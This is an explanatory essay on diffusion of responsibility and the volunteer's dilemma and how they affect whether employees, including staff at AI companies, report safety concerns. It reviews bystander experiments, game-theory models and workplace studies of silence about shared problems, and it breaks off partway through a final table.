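# Diffusion of responsibility and the reporting of safety concerns in AI companies and other firms

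## What diffusion of responsibility is, and what the first experiments showed

When an automatic fault message goes to a mailing list of eight engineers, each of them may leave it to the other seven. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. People feel less obliged to act when others could act too. It is one explanation of the bystander effect, the finding that a person is less likely to help or report when other witnesses are present. The American social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested the idea in the 1960s to explain why people fail to help strangers in emergencies. It is also relevant to companies, because a hazard at work usually has more than one witness. People in several departments may see the same defect in a car, and dozens of people at an AI company may see the same alarming test result.

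Suppose the message on the mailing list reports that a safety check has failed three nights running, and nobody answers it. The silence could have several causes that look the same from outside. One engineer may have failed to notice the message because she filters such mail into a folder she never opens. Another may have read it and assumed the fault was harmless because no colleague reacted, while his colleagues drew the same conclusion from his silence, which is called pluralistic ignorance. A third may have suspected a real fault but not wanted to look foolish in front of the whole list. Simply Psychology's *Bystander Effect In Psychology* calls this fear of being judged evaluation apprehension, and lists it with diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance as the processes that Latané and Darley identified in 1970.

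Two further obstacles matter more at work than on the street. The first is fear of retaliation, which can range from dismissal to quiet damage to a career. The second is futility, the belief that another report would change nothing, which an employee may hold after reporting the same fault twice. Diffusion of responsibility instead describes an engineer who thinks the fault is real and has no particular fear of raising it, but assumes that a colleague is already dealing with it.

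It helps to tell these apart by considering what would happen if the message had gone to only one person. Diffusion would disappear, since there would be nobody else to leave the matter to, and so would pluralistic ignorance, since there would be no calm colleagues to take a cue from. Fear of retaliation would remain and might grow, because everyone would know who had complained. Futility would remain too. The Decision Lab's *Bystander Effect* describes a similar experiment with young children by Maria Plötner and colleagues. The children helped less often when other people who could also have helped stood by. When the others were present but stuck behind a barrier, the children helped at a high rate, as they did when alone. Shyness in front of an audience would have held them back whether or not the others could help.

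### From noticing to acting

Latané and Darley treated helping as a series of decisions. A witness has to notice that something is happening, interpret it as a problem, feel responsible for dealing with it, know what to do, and then do it. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* explains that social pressures can block any of these steps.

| Obstacle | What the silent engineer might say afterwards | Step it blocks | If she alone had received the message |
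|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to notice | "I never opened it." | Notice | Mostly unchanged |
| Pluralistic ignorance | "Nobody else seemed worried." | Interpret | Gone |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "I assumed someone had dealt with it." | Feel responsible | Gone |
| No known channel | "I had no idea who handles that." | Know what to do | Unchanged |
| Fear of being judged | "I would have looked silly if I was wrong." | Act | Weaker |
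| Fear of retaliation | "You saw what happened to the last person." | Act | Unchanged or stronger |
| Futility | "I told them in March." | Act | Unchanged |

The steps are less separate in practice than the table's rows suggest. Fear of looking silly can also push a person towards the harmless reading at the second step, and the presence of others can interfere even with noticing. The psychology textbook of CNM, a community college in New Mexico, suggests that people in a group attend less to their surroundings, as if counting on the others to keep watch. The order of the steps is still useful when investigating a failure, because an employee who never grasped the danger did not reach the step at which diffusion operates. The silence of forty employees is therefore not evidence of diffusion until someone has shown that they knew of the danger.

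### The seizure experiment

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) begins with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which 38 neighbours supposedly watched without calling the police. The Decision Lab notes that testimony at the trial suggests some people did call and others did not understand what was going on, but the experiment does not depend on the original story being true.

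The participants were students at New York University. Darley and Latané told them they would discuss the personal problems of college life over an intercom, each in a separate room to spare them embarrassment. All the other speakers were tape recordings. In the first round, one speaker hesitantly mentioned that he was prone to seizures. In his second turn he grew loud and incoherent, asked for help, choked and went quiet, and the recording stopped 125 seconds after the turn began. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a participant could not consult the other listeners or find out whether any of them had gone for help. The experimenter had said he would not be listening. An assistant sat at the end of the corridor, and the researchers timed how long each participant took to leave the room, up to a limit of six minutes.

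In the main comparison, they varied how many other people the participant believed were listening. Of the 13 women who thought that only they could hear the victim, 85% reported the seizure before the recording stopped. The rate was 62% among the 26 women who thought one other person was listening, and 31% among the 13 who thought four others were. Everyone who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. No participant who had failed to report it within three minutes did so later.

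Pluralistic ignorance cannot explain the difference, because no participant could observe another listener's reaction. Darley and Latané had proposed three reasons why merely knowing of other witnesses might matter: each person carries a smaller share of the duty, each would carry a smaller share of the blame, and somebody may already have acted. Their design does not separate these reasons, which would call for different remedies at work. For example, everyone could see from a shared log of reports whether somebody had acted, but the log would not change how blame is shared.

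The participants who stayed silent were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms when the experimenter came in, and they asked about him ("Is he being taken care of?"). Darley and Latané had the impression that these people were still undecided about helping when time ran out. Personality measures, including scales for authoritarianism and social responsibility, showed no important link with the speed of reporting. In a variation with only five participants, the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward, and participants reported about as fast as before.

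Participants in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had made no difference to what they did, even though response rates were lower in larger groups. Employees who explain in an interview or a survey why they kept quiet may be no better at recognizing this influence on themselves, so studies that rely on their explanations could miss it.

### The smoke-filled room

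In a companion study, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) put the witnesses in sight of one another. Participants filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room through a vent. About 75% of those who sat alone reported it. When two confederates of the experimenters sat with the participant and behaved as if nothing unusual was happening, about 10% of participants did. When three genuine participants sat together, at least one of them reported the smoke in about 38% of groups. If each of the three had acted independently at the lone participant's rate, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups.

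Pluralistic ignorance fits this result better than diffusion of responsibility, which The Decision Lab partly credits for it. The participants could watch each other, the meaning of the smoke was unclear, and each of them was sitting in it, so leaving the matter to the others gave no one much protection. The seizure study and the smoke study often appear together as demonstrations of a single effect, but they concern different steps in deciding whether to act. In the seizure study, people mostly knew that they were hearing an emergency but did not know what the others were doing. In the smoke study, they could see what the others were doing and used it to judge what the smoke meant.

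### Five witnesses against one

For a victim, the chance that at least one witness acts matters more than the chance that any given witness does. If each of *n* witnesses acts independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five witnesses and the 31% rate from the seizure experiment, this is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, nearly the same as the 85% rate for a lone witness.

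| Witnesses, including the participant | Each one acts before the recording stops | At least one acts, if independent | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 62% | 86% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 31% | 84% | 166 seconds |

Darley and Latané gave this formula in a footnote and drew much the same conclusion. The near-perfect match is partly luck, because few people took part. Four of the 13 participants in the largest-group condition reported in time. If only three had, the estimate for five witnesses would drop to 73%, and if five had, it would rise to 91%. The small numbers don't change the general point that a weaker sense of duty in each individual need not make the group less safe.

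*Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how far individual willingness to help must fall before a victim is worse off with more bystanders. If a lone bystander helps half the time, each of three bystanders must help less than 21% of the time. The threshold falls quickly as the group grows. To match a lone witness who acts 85% of the time, each of five witnesses needs to act 32% of the time, and each of twenty only 9%.

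Fromell and colleagues also ran an experiment with money. Seven participants, each holding £10, decided privately whether to give some of it to an eighth, who had nothing. In the control version, the experimenters picked one of the seven at random and carried out that person's decision, whether or not it was to give. In the bystander version, they picked from among those who had chosen to give, so the eighth received money if at least one person was willing. The share of people who chose to give was 44% in the control version and 33% in the bystander version, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Recipients in the bystander version were still more likely to receive something, and their expected earnings were higher. These conditions are close to the best case for safety in numbers, because the need was obvious, nobody risked punishment for giving, and only one person had to give.

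The arithmetic is no longer reassuring if the witnesses tend to stay silent together. In the extreme case, where all five either act or keep quiet as a group, the chance that somebody acts is 31%, and adding witnesses doesn't raise it. More realistically, suppose that half the time something keeps the whole group quiet, such as a manager's remark that the fault is a known glitch, and that otherwise each person independently has a 62% chance of acting. Each person still acts 31% of the time on average, as in the seizure experiment, but somebody acts in only about half of all cases. The smoke-filled room is an example of this, since somebody acted in 38% of groups, when independent decisions would have given 98%. Any influence that reaches everyone at once has the same effect, and workplaces have many, such as a shared deadline, a dismissal that everybody heard about, or a common belief that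 the safety team has already looked into the problem.

Darley and Latané also found that bystanders were slower to help when others were present. The 84% figure refers to the end of the victim's speech. Forty-five seconds into the fit, about 50% of lone bystanders had helped, compared with none in the five-witness condition. Two groups can therefore reach the same rate of reporting even though one takes much longer, and when a danger can quickly cause harm, the slower group is less safe. This matters for early intervention, which means acting on a warning sign before the harm occurs, while the evidence is still incomplete.

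Who holds back also matters. Fromell and colleagues point out that a fall in the helping rate does little harm if the people who hold back are the least able to help, but a good deal of harm if they are the most able. In the fault-message example, a reply from the engineer who wrote the check is worth more than one from the newest member of the team.

### Later evidence

The bystander effect itself has held up. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 effect sizes from research between the 1960s and 2010, covering more than 7,700 participants. The overall effect was *g* = −0.35, so the presence of others lowered helping by roughly a third of a standard deviation. That is a modest effect, much smaller than the drop from 85% to 31% would suggest. The effect was weaker when people perceived the situation as dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and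 when the risk of stepping in was physical. In certain dangerous emergencies, the presence of others did not reduce helping at all. Fischer and colleagues' explanation is that people recognize a dangerous emergency as real more quickly and clearly. They pooled the studies with a fixed-effects model, which treats every study as measuring the same underlying quantity. That assumption fits poorly with the variation they report, so −0.35 is better read as a rough average.

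A more recent Spanish study, *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, looked directly at felt responsibility. It compared 806 people who read about an assault that they alone witnessed with 752 who read a version with other witnesses. The second group rated the bystander's responsibility slightly lower, at 5.14 against 5.45. They also rated the assault as slightly less severe, although they were reading a scenario and could not see how other witnesses reacted. The two groups did not differ significantly in their stated willingness to call the police or help the victim. What people say they would do in a scenario is weak evidence of what they do, but these results suggest that feeling slightly less responsible does not necessarily make people less likely to act.

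*Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined how often bystanders help victims in real conflicts. It used surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated arguments to serious violence. Bystanders counted as intervening if they tried to calm someone, blocked or pulled away an aggressor, consoled a victim or gave practical help. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, though on average just under four of the roughly 16 bystanders present did so. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.10.

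This study cannot challenge the existence of the bystander effect, though some writers, including The Decision Lab, think it does. Philpot and colleagues say they did not test whether a person is less likely to help in company than alone. As the five-witness calculation shows, each person can be less likely to help in company even when the group as a whole is likely to. Their 90.9% intervention rate is also well above earlier ones. Two studies of police case files found rates of 10.8% and 73.8%, and observers in bars recorded calming interventions in 26% to 40% of assaults. Part of the gap probably comes from better records, since a camera catches small gestures that a police report leaves out. The setting may also contribute, because the footage came from busy nightlife and business districts where many of the bystanders may have been drinking. The study is also correlational, so the larger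 crowds may have differed from the smaller groups in ways other than size.

### From street emergencies to risks at work

A fault that develops over months lacks most of the features that make bystanders likely to intervene in a street fight. A fight is easy to recognise, but a failed check, an odd sensor reading or a troubling exchange in a log could be a hazard or noise, and the people best placed to judge may disagree in good faith. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect when the danger was visible, when the perpetrator was present and when stepping in risked physical harm, and a technical risk usually has none of these features. However, they also found a weaker effect when the bystanders were not strangers, as is the case among colleagues. The size of the effect in a company therefore can't be inferred from the laboratory average and has to be estimated from the workplace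 studies.

People in a street can also see whether anyone has stepped in. At work, people usually report problems in a private message or a closed meeting. Like the students on the intercom, colleagues who know of the same problem are aware of each other but don't know what the others have done. Recipients of a group email are in the same position. In an experiment that The Decision Lab describes, students at Palermo University were less likely to answer a fellow student's request for help with a thesis when they believed it had gone to several recipients.

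Darley and Latané distinguished direct intervention, such as breaking up a fight, from reporting an emergency to someone qualified to handle it. Employees who see a technical danger mostly have to report it. In research on organisations, employee voice means raising ideas, problems or concerns with people at work who can act on them. Whistleblowing is when a current or former member of an organisation discloses wrongdoing or danger there to someone who may be able to stop it. Reporting is internal when it goes to someone inside the organisation and external when it goes to a regulator, the police, the press or another outsider. An engineer who answers the fault message is using voice. If she later reports the same fault to a regulator because her managers hid it, she is a whistleblower.

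In the laboratory, one report ended the emergency because the participant found the assistant, who took over. In a company, the person who receives a warning may lack the authority to act on it, or may assume that another department is handling it. Someone must then escalate the warning, which means passing it to a person with more authority or a duty to respond. The formula for five witnesses gives only the chance that someone makes a first report. If that report must then pass through three people, each of whom passes it on 80% of the time, it arrives about half the time, however many witnesses there were.

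A slow risk also does not force a decision. Listeners heard the seizure for about two minutes, and those who had not acted within three never did. An engineer with a doubtful test result can wait for next week's figures with little visible harm to herself, and so can each of her colleagues. Game theorists study such waiting as the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone gains if at least one person takes on the burden of acting, but each would rather someone else did.

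## Why each witness may wait for another: the volunteer's dilemma and its tests

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) reduced this kind of waiting to a simple game and linked it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had described. Each of *n* people decides whether to act, at the same time and without consulting the others. If at least one person acts, all *n* people gain *b*. Anyone who acts loses *c*, which is less than *b*. If nobody acts, nobody gains anything. For the engineers on the mailing list, *b* is the value to each of them of having the fault repaired before it does damage, and *c* is the lost afternoon and the awkward conversation with a manager.

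An engineer who reports gets *b* − *c* whatever her colleagues do. If she stays silent, she gets the full *b* when somebody else reports and nothing when nobody does. A lone witness therefore always reports. When there are other witnesses, she does better to stay silent if she expects one of them to report, and to report if she expects that none of them will.

### The chance that nobody acts

Suppose that the witnesses are all alike and have no way of arranging who will act, so that each stays silent with the same probability *q*. In equilibrium nobody can do better by changing her own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. A person who sometimes reports and sometimes doesn't must therefore find the two options equally good, and this condition fixes *q*:

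1. Reporting is worth b − c.
2. Silence is worth b unless all n − 1 others are silent too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). Its expected value is b(1 − q^(n−1)).
3. The two are equal when q^(n−1) = c/b.
4. Each person therefore stays silent with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and all *n* are silent together with probability q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If reporting costs a tenth of what it gains, so that c/b = 0.1, the formulas give these figures:

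| Witnesses | Each one reports | Nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 4.6% | 9.5% |

Each person reports less often in a larger group, as expected. More surprisingly, the last column shows that total silence becomes more likely as witnesses are added. This follows from the third step. In a group of any size, each witness must face the same 10% chance that all the others are silent, because otherwise she would have a clear reason to report or not to. Total silence requires that she stay silent too, which she does 10% of the time with two witnesses and 77% of the time with ten. As the group grows, her own silence becomes nearly certain, so the chance that nobody reports approaches 10%. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* presents a 2020 version of the model for people who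 pass an injured person on their way out of a room, and the chance of a rescue levels off in the same way.

The chance that every witness stays silent cannot exceed the ratio of cost to gain, so a change in the cost can matter much more than a change in the number of witnesses. If fear of retaliation raised the cost from a tenth of the gain to half of it, the chance that ten witnesses all stay silent would rise from about 8% to 46%.

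### Settling on one person

The game also has *n* unequal equilibria, in each of which exactly one person acts. If everyone knows that Maria will report the fault, her colleagues gain nothing by reporting it too. Maria would rather report than let the fault go unrepaired, so she has no reason to back out. The fault always gets reported, and only one person bears the burden.

The players have difficulty agreeing on who should volunteer. *Conceptualizing 'Cooperation' and 'Defection' in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Raub, 2022) describes this as a bargaining problem, because every player prefers an equilibrium in which somebody else volunteers. Nothing in the game distinguishes one player from the rest, and people who decide simultaneously can't bargain. They may all leave it to each other, or several may volunteer when one would have been enough.

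In the equal equilibrium, witnesses gain nothing on average from having colleagues to rely on. Each person's expected payoff is *b* − *c*, the same as if she always reported. If ten engineers each gain 10 from a repair and a report costs 1, each can expect 9. If they could draw lots beforehand and hold the loser to reporting, each could expect 9.9, but the basic game rules out such an agreement. Diekmann concluded that the question of what a rational person should do has a definite answer only when the players can communicate freely. Colleagues in a workplace usually can communicate, and their employer can also name a responsible person in advance.

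### What the game leaves out

Everyone in the game knows that the danger is real. If the ten engineers instead think there is only a 50% chance that the fault is real, the expected gain from reporting halves and the ratio of cost to gain doubles to 0.2. When the fault is real, they all stay silent about 17% of the time. This calculation treats their doubt as fixed, but pluralistic ignorance can deepen it.

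The players also face identical costs, whereas a senior engineer with a secure job risks less by reporting than a contractor does. When costs are unequal, the mixed equilibrium has the person with the higher cost report more often. Suppose that reporting costs the senior engineer a tenth of the gain and the contractor half of it. Each person must stay silent just often enough to leave the other indifferent between reporting and waiting, so the contractor reports 90% of the time and the senior engineer only 50%. It is hard to believe that people behave like this. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reviews experiments by Healy and Pate, who mainly studied unequal costs and found that people volunteered less when it cost them more. The mixed equilibrium is better treated as a benchmark for people who are alike and cannot coordinate than as a description of a real team.

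A witness who would feel guilty if nobody prevented the harm has more to gain from a report, which is equivalent to a larger *b*. If her guilt shrinks as more people share the blame, she has a second reason to hold back in a group. The first reason, that somebody else may act, holds back Diekmann's players even though the outcome matters to them as much in a group as it would alone. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, thinks both reasons probably operate. He cites an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which people deciding in a group acted as if they cared less about the person who depended on them.

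The basic game also leaves out timing. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a version in which players can see whether anyone has acted, so each must decide how long to wait for someone else to go first. Babcock and colleagues, whose experiment Kopányi-Peuker reviews, gave groups of three people two minutes in which any one of them could make an investment that benefited all three. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, but in roughly two-thirds of these the investment came at the very last moment. Unlike the participants, who knew when the two minutes would end, engineers who watch a fault develop usually don't know how long they have. If the harm grows every week, a report at the last moment may come too late to prevent most of it.

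### Insiders who could tell the outsiders

*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a second potential whistleblower makes the first less likely to speak. The experiment adapted the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and another can reject the offer if it seems unfair. In this version, the proposer divided a pot among several responders. Some responders, called insiders, knew the size of the pot, while the others, called outsiders, did not. An insider could pay to reveal it. The experiment varied whether one or two insiders could do this.

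Insiders had a financial reason to reveal the size of the pot only when it was small. An outsider who didn't know how little there was to share might think even a fair offer was stingy and reject it, at the insider's expense. When the pot was large, only concern for others could explain why an insider would pay to speak.

Choo and colleagues found that when only one insider could reveal the size of the pot, close to 60% did so, whether the pot was small or large. When a second insider could also reveal it, the rate for large pots fell to 20%. For small pots, they found no diffusion of responsibility, even though each insider could have saved the cost by letting the other reveal the size.

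For the outsiders, the drop to 20% outweighed the advantage of having a second insider. If two insiders decide independently and each speaks 20% of the time, at least one speaks in 36% of cases, compared with about 60% for a lone insider. Each would have had to speak about 37% of the time to match the lone insider. With a small pot, if each of the two speaks 60% of the time, at least one would speak in 84% of cases.

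This is nearly the opposite of what Diekmann's game predicts. His players gain from a report but hold back to avoid the loss that comes with making one. Here, the insiders who stood to gain did not hold back, while those with no financial stake in the disclosure did. In an earlier version of the study, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility*, Grimm, Choo and colleagues (2016) concluded that whistleblowing policies should make sure potential whistleblowers see a gain for their own group, and need not address free riding among insiders.

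The first half of that advice applies to dangers whose victims are outside the company. If a fault will wreck the engineers' own product launch, they are like the insiders with the small pot, because they benefit if somebody reports it. If it will hurt only members of the public, they are closer to the insiders with the large pot, and the experiment suggests that a second witness may then do more harm than good. However, speaking up in the laboratory cost a sum of money and put nobody's career at risk. The second half of the advice also rests on a comparison between one insider and two, and people in larger groups sometimes hold back even when they would benefit from a report.

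### Larger groups

Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the volunteer's dilemma once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid €5 in one version and €8 in the other. When volunteering cost €5, 31% volunteered in groups of 3 and 20% in groups of 15. The rate then stopped falling, and 21% volunteered in the group of about 100, where the mixed equilibrium predicts less than 1%.

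So many people volunteered that larger groups did not fail more often, contrary to the prediction. In equilibrium, a group of 15 with the lower cost should find a volunteer only about half the time, but in the experiment every group of 15 or more had at least one, at either cost. Groups of three did worse, succeeding 67% of the time at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. Kopányi-Peuker had only six groups of 15 at each cost and one group at each larger size, so the large groups' perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. The individual volunteering rates are based on many more decisions.

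Other researchers have found much the same. In a study that Kopányi-Peuker reviews, Goeree and colleagues had groups of two to 12 people play the game repeatedly. People in larger groups volunteered less often, but those groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments on the game support the predicted fall in individual volunteering but typically find no evidence that larger groups are less likely to have a volunteer. One explanation is that people don't calculate exactly. If each person has some chance of volunteering even when the equilibrium strategy is not to, the chance that at least one person does so grows with the group.

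Campos-Mercade offers another explanation, which changes what one should expect from a lone witness. Diekmann's lone witness always acts, so a group can only do worse. In practice some people would not report even if they were alone, because the outcome is worth less to them than the cost. Campos-Mercade therefore divides people into those who would act alone and those who never act, and assumes that everyone knows the proportions but not who is who. The willing people then act more often when they expect fewer others to be willing. His formulas give these figures for ten witnesses and the same cost ratio of 0.1:

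| Share who would report if alone | A lone witness reports | Each willing witness among ten reports | At least one of the ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 23% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 65% |

Ten witnesses are less likely to produce a report than one witness only when more than about 92% of people would report alone. When few would, the group is much more likely to produce one, because it is more likely to include a willing person, and that person doesn't expect the others to act. Campos-Mercade applies this to whistleblowing. If few workers are willing to face retaliation, a group of witnesses is more likely to report malpractice than a single witness is. If most are willing, the single witness is more likely to report it.

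The result depends on willing witnesses correctly judging how willing their colleagues are. Suppose only 10% of staff would report alone, but those few believe half would. Each of them then reports 45% of the time instead of always, and the chance that at least one of ten witnesses speaks up falls from 65% to 37%. The model also treats each witness's willingness as independent of the others', which is wrong when they all share the same fear.

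### Do people hold back because they expect others to act?

Campos-Mercade tested the model in a preregistered experiment with 378 participants in Hamburg. One, two or three people, each with €10, decided separately whether to pay €3. If at least one of them paid, a recipient who had nothing received €5. Everyone decided before learning whether they would be a decision-maker or a recipient. Across all rounds, people paid 56% of the time when they decided alone, 43% in pairs and 36% in threes.

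He then put participants into new pools of six, from which the computer drew the groups, and told them how many members of their pool had paid when deciding alone in the first part. Some pools consisted mostly of people who had paid, with an average of about five in six. In others the average was between one and two. Willing participants, meaning those who had paid when alone, paid at these rates:

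| Number deciding | In a mostly unwilling pool | In a mostly willing pool |
|---|---|---|
| One | About 85% | About 85% |
| Two | 69% | 52% |
| Three | 60% | 40% |

When the recipient depended on a participant alone (top row), learning that they were among generous people did not make participants more or less generous. They held back more only when one of those generous people could pay instead.

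In the last part, participants stated what they would do for every possible mix of people in their pool. When all six were willing, a lone decision-maker was more likely to pay the recipient than a group was, by 18 percentage points compared with a group of two and 9 points compared with a group of three. When only one of the six was willing, the groups were more likely to pay, by 19 and 29 points respectively. The advantage shifted from groups to lone decision-makers when about five of the six were willing.

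Campos-Mercade found a similar turning point in 80 of the studies that Fischer and colleagues collected. A group was more likely than a lone bystander to provide help in 48 of them and less likely in 32. Lone bystanders tended to do better than groups in studies where more than about 80% of them helped. This is weaker support than it appears, as he acknowledges, because the helping rate of lone bystanders is on both sides of the comparison. A study that recorded a high rate by chance would also make groups look worse.

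Fromell and colleagues looked for the same motive in their experiment with seven potential givers and found no sign of it. They asked the participants how many of the others they thought had given money. Those who gave nothing expected less giving from others than those who gave did, whereas they should have expected more if they kept their money because they counted on others to be generous. Another 122 people rated how socially appropriate each possible gift was, and they judged giving nothing about as harshly when other people's gifts could make up for it as when they could not. This counts against the idea that the presence of other potential givers makes it more acceptable to do nothing.

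From the giving rates in that experiment, Fromell and colleagues calculated that a recipient had a 94% chance of getting something in the bystander version and 44% in the control version, with expected earnings of £2.55 and £1.44. The people who gave did not give significantly less in the bystander version. But most of the recipients' gain came from the rules, since only one of seven people had to be willing to give in the bystander version. The giving rate would have had to fall from 44% to below 8% before recipients had a lower chance of receiving anything than in the control version. Extra givers also added no cost, whereas in Diekmann's game every volunteer pays the full cost.

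The two experiments support different conclusions about motive, and Campos-Mercade's is the better test. Fromell and colleagues compared people who already held different beliefs, and they point out that people tend to assume others behave as they do. Someone who keeps her money may therefore expect others to keep theirs just because she kept hers. Campos-Mercade assigned willing participants to their pools at random, so the difference in what they knew about the others can explain why they paid less.

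## When everyone on the team knows: workplace studies of silence about shared problems

Participants in Campos-Mercade's experiment knew how many members of their pool had been willing to pay. Employees seldom know this about their colleagues, but they often know who else has seen a problem. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) claim in *The voice bystander effect* that the more certain an employee is that her colleagues have the same information, the less responsible she feels for taking it to the manager. As a result, a whole team may know that a supplier is failing without anyone telling the manager.

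### Three studies of open secrets

Hussain and colleagues surveyed 132 employees and their 25 managers at a Fortune 500 company. *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), from Maryland Smith, the business school where two of the researchers worked, describes it as an electronics company. Employees were less willing to speak up about problems they thought their colleagues also knew about.

This correlation could arise without any diffusion of responsibility. If someone reports a fault early, the manager may have it repaired before most of the team hears of it, whereas an unreported fault remains and becomes common knowledge. In that case, silence would cause the widespread knowledge rather than result from it.

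The two experiments are less open to this objection because the researchers controlled the situation. In one, 163 business undergraduates worked in a laboratory version of a hierarchy. In the other, 440 American workers in various jobs responded to a scenario online. The results again supported the claim that people feel less responsible for passing on information, and are less likely to do so, when their peers also have it. The students had no career at stake and the workers were responding only to a description, but the survey covered people with real jobs and managers. The agreement between the three studies is therefore more persuasive than any one of them, although they all come from the same team.

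Fear or a sense of futility could still explain the pattern. A problem that everyone knows about is often an old one, and staff may have given up on it. According to Maryland Smith, the results of all three studies held when the researchers controlled for whether participants felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. This amounts to comparing people who gave similar answers about safety and futility but differed in how widely they believed the information was shared. The control only accounts for what the questions measured, so it could miss someone who feels safe talking to her manager in general but avoids the one subject that makes him angry.

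An employee who believes that the whole team knows about a fault may also stay silent because she assumes the manager knows too and thinks there is nothing left to report. This is easy to confuse with diffusion, in which she would leave the report to a colleague. The question about whether speaking up would make a difference probably measures some of this. The distinction matters in practice because a manager can correct the mistaken belief by regularly telling the team which problems she knows about, but that would do less for employees who realise she doesn't know and expect someone else to tell her.

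Maryland Smith compares the effect to a car breaking down. On a busy road, nobody may stop because each driver assumes somebody else will, while on a quiet road the driver is more likely to get help. This analogy goes further than the studies' finding, because it is about whether anyone helps, and the finding is about how willing each employee is to speak. The electronics company had about five surveyed employees for each manager. Suppose an employee who alone knew of a problem would raise it half the time. If all five knew and decided independently, the manager would be less likely to hear about it only if each employee's chance of speaking up fell below 13%. That threshold would be higher if something discouraged all five at once, such as a bad-tempered meeting with the manager.

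### Colleagues who have the manager's ear

Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest when an employee's peers, on average, had good relationships with the manager, and their results supported this. An employee can reasonably assume that the problem will come up if her colleagues chat with the manager every day, but she has less reason to leave it to them if they barely speak to him. This fits the experiments by Plötner and Campos-Mercade, in which people held back more when others were able or likely to help.

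This complicates the common advice that managers who want candour should build trust with their staff. An employee who has a good relationship with her manager should find it easier to raise a problem. But when a manager gets on well with all ten members of a team, each of them has nine colleagues who could plausibly raise it instead, which gives each person more reason to wait. Which effect is larger will vary between teams, and a manager who finds everyone friendly and relaxed can't take that as evidence that she is hearing about the problems.

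A team's average relationship with its manager may also hide how much the individual relationships differ. In one team, everybody gets on fairly well with the manager, so nobody is the obvious person to raise a problem. In another, a deputy talks to him constantly and the rest hardly do. The volunteer's dilemma suggests that the second team could be more reliable, provided that the deputy knows about the problem and knows that the others are relying on her, because this is close to the unequal equilibrium in which exactly one person acts.

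The survey is also weaker evidence about relationships than its sample of 132 employees suggests. Colleagues on the same team have mostly the same peers, so the quality of those peers' relationships varies mainly between teams, and there were only 25 managers. A few unusual teams could strongly affect the result.

The Institute for PR, a public relations research body that summarised the study, also warns that encouraging employees to share information widely can have the same effect. Maryland Smith's *Rumors, Open Secrets and Tesla’s Blind Spot* suggests that online rumour mills might hinder reform at companies with cultural problems, even though they give employees a voice. Hundreds of people can learn about a problem from a complaint on an anonymous forum without any of them being made responsible for raising it. This goes beyond the studies, which did not compare companies with and without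 such forums.

Restricting knowledge of dangers to fewer people would be a mistake, because if only one engineer sees a test result, the company depends entirely on her judgement and courage. The Institute for PR recommends emphasising what each employee in particular can contribute, which doesn't require restricting information. For example, a manager could ask the engineer who ran the test what worried her about it, rather than asking ten people at the end of a meeting whether anyone has concerns, which lets each of them wait for someone else to speak.

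### Strong and weak evidence of fraud

Reporting fraud is more serious than mentioning a failing supplier, which doesn't necessarily involve accusing a colleague. The witness may also be uncertain that the fraud happened. *Reporting Fraud* (Brink, Eller and Gan, 2015) describes an experiment that tested whether managers' willingness to report a fraudulent act depended on whether other employees also knew about it and on how strong the evidence was.

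Brink and colleagues found that when the evidence of fraud was strong, people who were the only ones who knew about it were more likely to report it than people who believed that others knew too. They found no such difference when the evidence was weak.

They also measured how personally responsible people felt for reporting. A statistical analysis indicated that people who believed others knew were less likely to report because they felt less responsible. This supports diffusion more directly than the Spanish study of partner violence did. However, this kind of analysis cannot fully establish whether the feeling came before the decision not to report. Someone who has already decided not to report may say she feels less responsible because that makes the decision easier to defend.

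When the evidence was weak, the difference between people who alone knew of a problem and those whose colleagues also knew may have disappeared because both groups stayed silent, so the result does not show that people reported readily when they were unsure. An accountant who thinks an odd invoice is probably a clerical error does not feel responsible for reporting it, so she has no responsibility to shift onto her colleagues.

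Other explanations are possible. When the evidence is weak, colleagues who have seen the same thing can back up a report, and knowing this might reassure people enough to offset the temptation to leave the reporting to someone else. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest difference.

Diekmann's game makes it possible to work out how doubt should affect people who weigh costs and gains. Suppose, as before, that a report costs a tenth of what it gains if the danger is real, and that a false alarm costs just as much and gains nothing. The witnesses are all alike and agree on how likely the danger is:

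| Chance that the danger is real | A lone witness reports | Each of five reports | At least one of five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 44% | 94% |
| 50% | 100% | 33% | 87% |
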